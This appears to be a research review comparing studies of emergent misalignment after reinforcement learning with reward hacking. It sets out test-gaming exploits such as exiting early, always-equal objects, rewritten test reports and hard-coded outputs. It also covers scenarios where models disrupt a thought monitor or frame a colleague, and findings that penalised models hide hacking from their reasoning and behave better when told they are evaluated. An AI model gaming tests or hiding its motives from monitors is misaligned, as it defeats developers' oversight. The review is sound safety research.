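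Much of the interest in this kind of emergent misalignment comes from a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. According to researchers who tried to replicate it, models that learned to hack in Anthropic's training environments went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals. Outsiders don't have access to those models or environments, so the replications use open-weight models and public coding problems.

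### A replication with the exploits disabled

At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion) on hard competition programming problems. Three exploits worked on every problem. A program could exit before the tests ran, return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, or rewrite the test report so that every test appeared to pass. In one version, the prompt described the exploits and included a request not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention the exploits, which the model learned about from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead. Both versions had a control with the exploits disabled.

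All four models learned to hack from the hints under most training settings. Both Olmo models also learned to hack from the documents, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

For misalignment, Golechha and colleagues began with six tests from the Anthropic study and dropped two that suited open models badly. One had counted the answer "I do not have goals" as misaligned, and the other required the model to decode a cipher. Two of the remaining tests ask questions, either open-ended ones or ones about oversight and autonomy. The other two are scenarios:

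- In Monitor Disruption, the model works at a company that is about to install a system for detecting misaligned thoughts, and it can try to stop the installation.
- In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant that can invent a rule violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading.

The original judges sometimes mistook garbled text for scheming, so the researchers replaced them with a stricter one that flagged only clear ill intent. These are the results for the four document-trained runs that learned to hack.

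| Run | Open-ended questions | Oversight questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

Each reported average equals the sum of the four rates divided by six, so the two dropped tests seem to have been counted as zeros. Dividing by four gives averages of about 19%, 15%, 9% and 9%. Either way, the two scenarios account for 82% to 90% of each run's total. The models rarely gave malicious answers to questions, but they were much more willing to frame someone when the scenario gave them something to gain. This looks like a less general change in character than the word "misalignment" suggests.

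Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 7B, which has the highest scores in the table, because its control also drifted slightly towards misalignment even though it had no exploits to learn. If we had compared Olmo 7B with the untrained model instead, we would have wrongly attributed that drift to the exploits.

The runs with hints are harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues highlight four of them, with averages from 4.0% to 6.4%, but the control for these runs used only one KL penalty, 0.02. The penalty may affect misalignment as well as hacking. Only one of the four, an Olmo 7B run that averaged 4.3%, had the same penalty. The other three had no penalty, so any gap between them and the control could come from the exploits or from the missing penalty. For most runs, the researchers also chose the checkpoint just after hacking peaked.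 A control run has no such peak, so the two arms may differ in how much training they had.

The controls may have learned little. In a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom say the problems were filtered to those with a success rate below 2%. At 2%, a group of 16 attempts would contain no honest success about 72% of the time. The control would learn nothing from such a group except through a small reward for correct formatting, while a model with working exploits could earn the full reward on every problem.

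For comparison, Golechha and colleagues also finetuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, a standard way to produce emergent misalignment, and its average misalignment rose by only about 4 points. Their most misaligned run, on Olmo 7B, came from a configuration mistake that gave document-trained models the hints as well. It averaged 14.8% misalignment and framed the colleague 71% of the time. GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned with the same combination of document training and hints.

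### Llama-3.3-70B and the patched environment

Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect. Their hackable environment had 103 coding problems and two exploits: exiting early and hard-coding the expected outputs. The prompt described both exploits without forbidding them. They did five training runs per condition with hints alone and four per condition with hints and synthetic documents.

The misalignment score is the average of ten numbers. Eight are an AI judge's ratings of conversations in which another AI model tries to draw out bad behaviour, and the other two are the rates of misconduct in Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean a model misbehaves 30% of the time. The original Llama model already scores well above zero.

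With hints alone, misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, and it fell in the runs with the patched environment. Jose and Stastny hoped that their documents in praise of hacking would prevent the rise. The documents led the model to speak well of reward hacking, defend that view in debate, and rate its own hacks as better behaviour than the original model did. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents.

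Part of this difference existed before reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the rate of misconduct in the Monitor Disruption test from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to an average of ten tests. Jose and Stastny therefore repeated the analysis without that test and report the scores in an appendix.

| Score without Monitor Disruption | Before reinforcement learning | After hackable training | After robust training |
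|---|---|---|---|
| Hints and documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.334 |
| Hints only | 0.265 | 0.298 | Shown only in a chart |

Hackable training raised the document-trained model's score by 0.134, while robust training raised it by 0.036. The loophole therefore accounts for 0.098, or about three-quarters of the rise. The 0.036 rise under robust training is slightly larger than the whole 0.033 rise under hackable training in the model that had only hints. To link that model's rise to the loophole, we have to rely on the chart and on the robust arm's movement in the opposite direction.

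### How much reward could the robust arm earn?

Jose and Stastny based their environment on the contradictory coding tasks that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini introduced in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). In one example, the model has to count certain integers in a range. The correct count for one input is 2, but the altered test expects 3, so every correct program fails. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, the success rate on their impossible software tasks fell to nearly zero.

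The effect of such tests in Jose and Stastny's robust arm depends on how the patch works. The paper describes the robust environment only as the same one with all its vulnerabilities patched. If the tests stayed wrong, almost every attempt would earn the same reward, and the robust models would have changed little in training. If the patch also corrected the tests, the robust models could learn to program honestly, but the arms would then differ in more than their loopholes, because only the robust arm would offer an honest way to earn the reward.

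The robust arm's scores moved, which suggests it received some training. But the score before training comes from a single model, so part of the movement could be noise. The share of groups with unequal rewards would show how much the robust arm had to learn from. Without that figure, the gap of 0.098 may partly come from one arm having trained more than the other.

### Rewarding the same exploit under another description

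A third arm can help. It has the same hackable grader as the first, but its training prompt presents hacking as acceptable. Researchers remove this "inoculation prompt" before testing. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed the idea for supervised finetuning in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one of their examples, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and a suitable instruction during training could suppress one habit but not the other.

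Jose and Stastny used two such prompts. In one, they asked the model to hack because this would help the developers understand their environments, and called hacking "helpful, aligned behavior". In the other, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script and that the task description was just a guide. The inoculated models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack.

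This result partly offsets the doubts about the robust arm. The inoculated models earned reward from the same exploits on the same problems, so they weren't undertrained. If either reinforcement learning on these problems or producing the exploit code were enough to make Llama misaligned, the inoculated models should have become misaligned too. Their low scores suggest that the effect depends on how the prompt describes the exploit. A model that cheats may learn that it is the kind of model that cheats, unless it was told to cheat and so was only following instructions.

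The inoculated model may instead have tied its new behaviour to the training prompt, so that removing the prompt hides the behaviour. Riché and Warncke (2026) raise this problem in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, which repeats seven finetuning experiments from earlier work on inoculation. Researchers can check for it by running the misalignment tests with and without the inoculation prompt, and by measuring the hack rate without it. If the model no longer hacks without the prompt, its good behaviour elsewhere is weak evidence of what it learned from the exploit.

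A fourth arm would help too, with the inoculation prompt and the robust grader. The prompt may affect conduct by itself, and this arm would show by how much. Researchers could then compare the effect of the loophole under the two descriptions:

(hackable − robust) with the ordinary prompt, and

(hackable − robust) with the inoculation prompt.

If inoculation works as Jose and Stastny's results suggest, the first difference should be clearly positive and the second close to zero.

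The choice of inoculation prompt also matters. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the prompt about passing the grading script worked unreliably on the document-trained model, even though the documents had already presented hacking as acceptable. Jose (2026), in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?*, suggests that more complex traits may need quite detailed inoculation prompts. If an inoculated arm becomes misaligned, the reason may therefore just be that the prompt was wrong.

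Golechha and colleagues did not find the same protection. They trained Olmo 7B once with each of six endings to the prompt, some encouraging hacking and some forbidding it. The model learned to hack with all six, fastest when asked to, and the highest rates of misconduct in the two scenarios came from inoculated runs. This is the opposite of what inoculation should do, but there was only one run per prompt, and misalignment was low throughout, so the experiment couldn't show much about prevention. All six runs also had a KL penalty of 0.02, and later runs suggested that misalignment is higher without one.

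### Why the results conflict

Yudelson and Ivanov, whose models hacked in many new environments, found essentially no emergent misalignment. A smaller informal study, *Research note on negated reward hacking* (2026), also found very little. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 93 coding problems with faulty tests, with two runs per condition, and found no clear link between a run's hack rate and its misalignment.

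| Study | Models | How the hacking started | Exploits available | Robust arm | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints, documents or both | Three | Yes | Uneven, mostly in two scenarios |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Hints, with or without documents | Two | Yes | Yes, and more with documents |
| *Research note on negated reward hacking* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Documents | Two taught, but models mostly hardcoded answers | No | Little |
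| Yudelson and Ivanov | gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 | Unaided | Many | No | Essentially none |

Golechha and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of model matters, because they trained two model families on the same problems. With hints, most models scored higher than the control on the two scenarios, but GPT-OSS 120B hardly did. Yudelson and Ivanov's null result includes the same model. EleutherAI found that the GPT-OSS family carries hacking over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen3, so GPT-OSS 120B isn't simply bad at generalising from hacks. It can also become misaligned, as it did after supervised finetuning. Reinforcement learning on exploits may not lead GPT-OSS to connect hacking with wrongdoing in general. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may make this connection less strongly than Claude does, or may have a weaker sense of themselves as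 the ones doing wrong.

**Hints and documents.** Documents can make the effect larger. Jose and Stastny's hackable training raised misalignment about four times as much in the document-trained model as in the one with hints alone. They also wrote roughly 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes matter. A model trained on these documents gave many more consequentialist answers to moral questions after learning to hack. Neither the documents nor the hacking alone had much effect on these answers. The documents about hackers that a model is trained on can therefore influence how learning to hack changes it, although the documents that praised hacking had the opposite of their intended effect.

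In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, Olmo 7B was much more misaligned when trained on the documents than when given hints, but Olmo 32B was not. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the documents, because the document-trained Olmo models started from an earlier stage of training than the ones with hints. Both replications found some misalignment with hints alone, so the documents aren't necessary for it.

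Document training also adds random variation that repeating only the reinforcement learning doesn't capture. In *Research note on negated reward hacking*, training on the same documents with two different seeds gave average misalignment of 6.2% and 14.2% before any reinforcement learning, compared with 2.3% for the original model. With a second set of documents, which labelled the same information as false, the figures were 14.7% and 7.3%. Golechha and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning but started each set of runs from a single document-trained model, as did Jose and Stastny. Some of the apparent effect of the documents' content may therefore be due to the seed.

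**The variety of exploits.** Golechha and colleagues expect more varied exploits to produce more misalignment, because a model can memorise three exploits but may have to learn a general habit of seeking reward when there are many. So far, the results show the opposite pattern. Yudelson and Ivanov had the most varied exploits and found the least misalignment, while Jose and Stastny had two and found a clear rise. This might be because a few exploits encourage a model to see itself as a cheat, while many teach it separate skills. But the studies differ in so many other ways that comparing them gives only weak evidence about variety. Testing its effect would require training the same model with two exploits and with twenty, with a robust arm for each.

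In their follow-up, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained Olmo 32B with and without a KL penalty, using three seeds. The models learned to hack either way. They usually wrote about the hack in their reasoning when trained without the penalty, but with it they tended to write as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. Models that reasoned openly about hacking scored significantly higher for misalignment.

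The researchers then kept the penalty but took away a little reward when the reasoning didn't match the answer. The reasoning became open again, and misalignment was higher. The penalised models' lower scores therefore can't be due only to their closeness to the original model. Models may generalise more broadly from cheating when they write out the decision to cheat. Or, as Golechha and colleagues suggest in their first study, the tests may miss misconduct in models that have learned to leave their motives out of their reasoning. These runs had no robust arm, so they show how misalignment varies among hacking models but not how much of it the exploit caused.

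The penalty can't explain the main disagreement, though. Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty, and one of their models often wrote openly that it was going to cheat. By this account, their experiment should have produced more misalignment than the others.

**The choice of tests.** Golechha and colleagues' models would have shown very little misalignment in a study that only asked questions, but a great deal in one that used only Frame Colleague. A strict judge that flags only clear ill intent will also give lower rates than one that scores disappointing or worrying behaviour as well. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested. A misaligned Olmo 32B model behaved better when Golechha and colleagues told it that it was being evaluated than when they told it to act ethically, though the samples were small. But differences between tests can't explain everything, because Yudelson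 and Ivanov ran Monitor Disruption and the other tests from the Anthropic study and still found no rise.

The model and how it has learned to think about hacking seem the most likely causes, because the evidence for each includes comparisons within a single study. To test them together, researchers could train Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b in each other's environments, with ordinary and inoculation prompts and a robust arm in which the models can earn reward honestly. If Llama became misaligned in both environments and gpt-oss-120b in neither, the difference would lie in the models. If both became misaligned only in Jose and Stastny's environment, the cause would be something about that environment, such as its hints or its small number of exploits.
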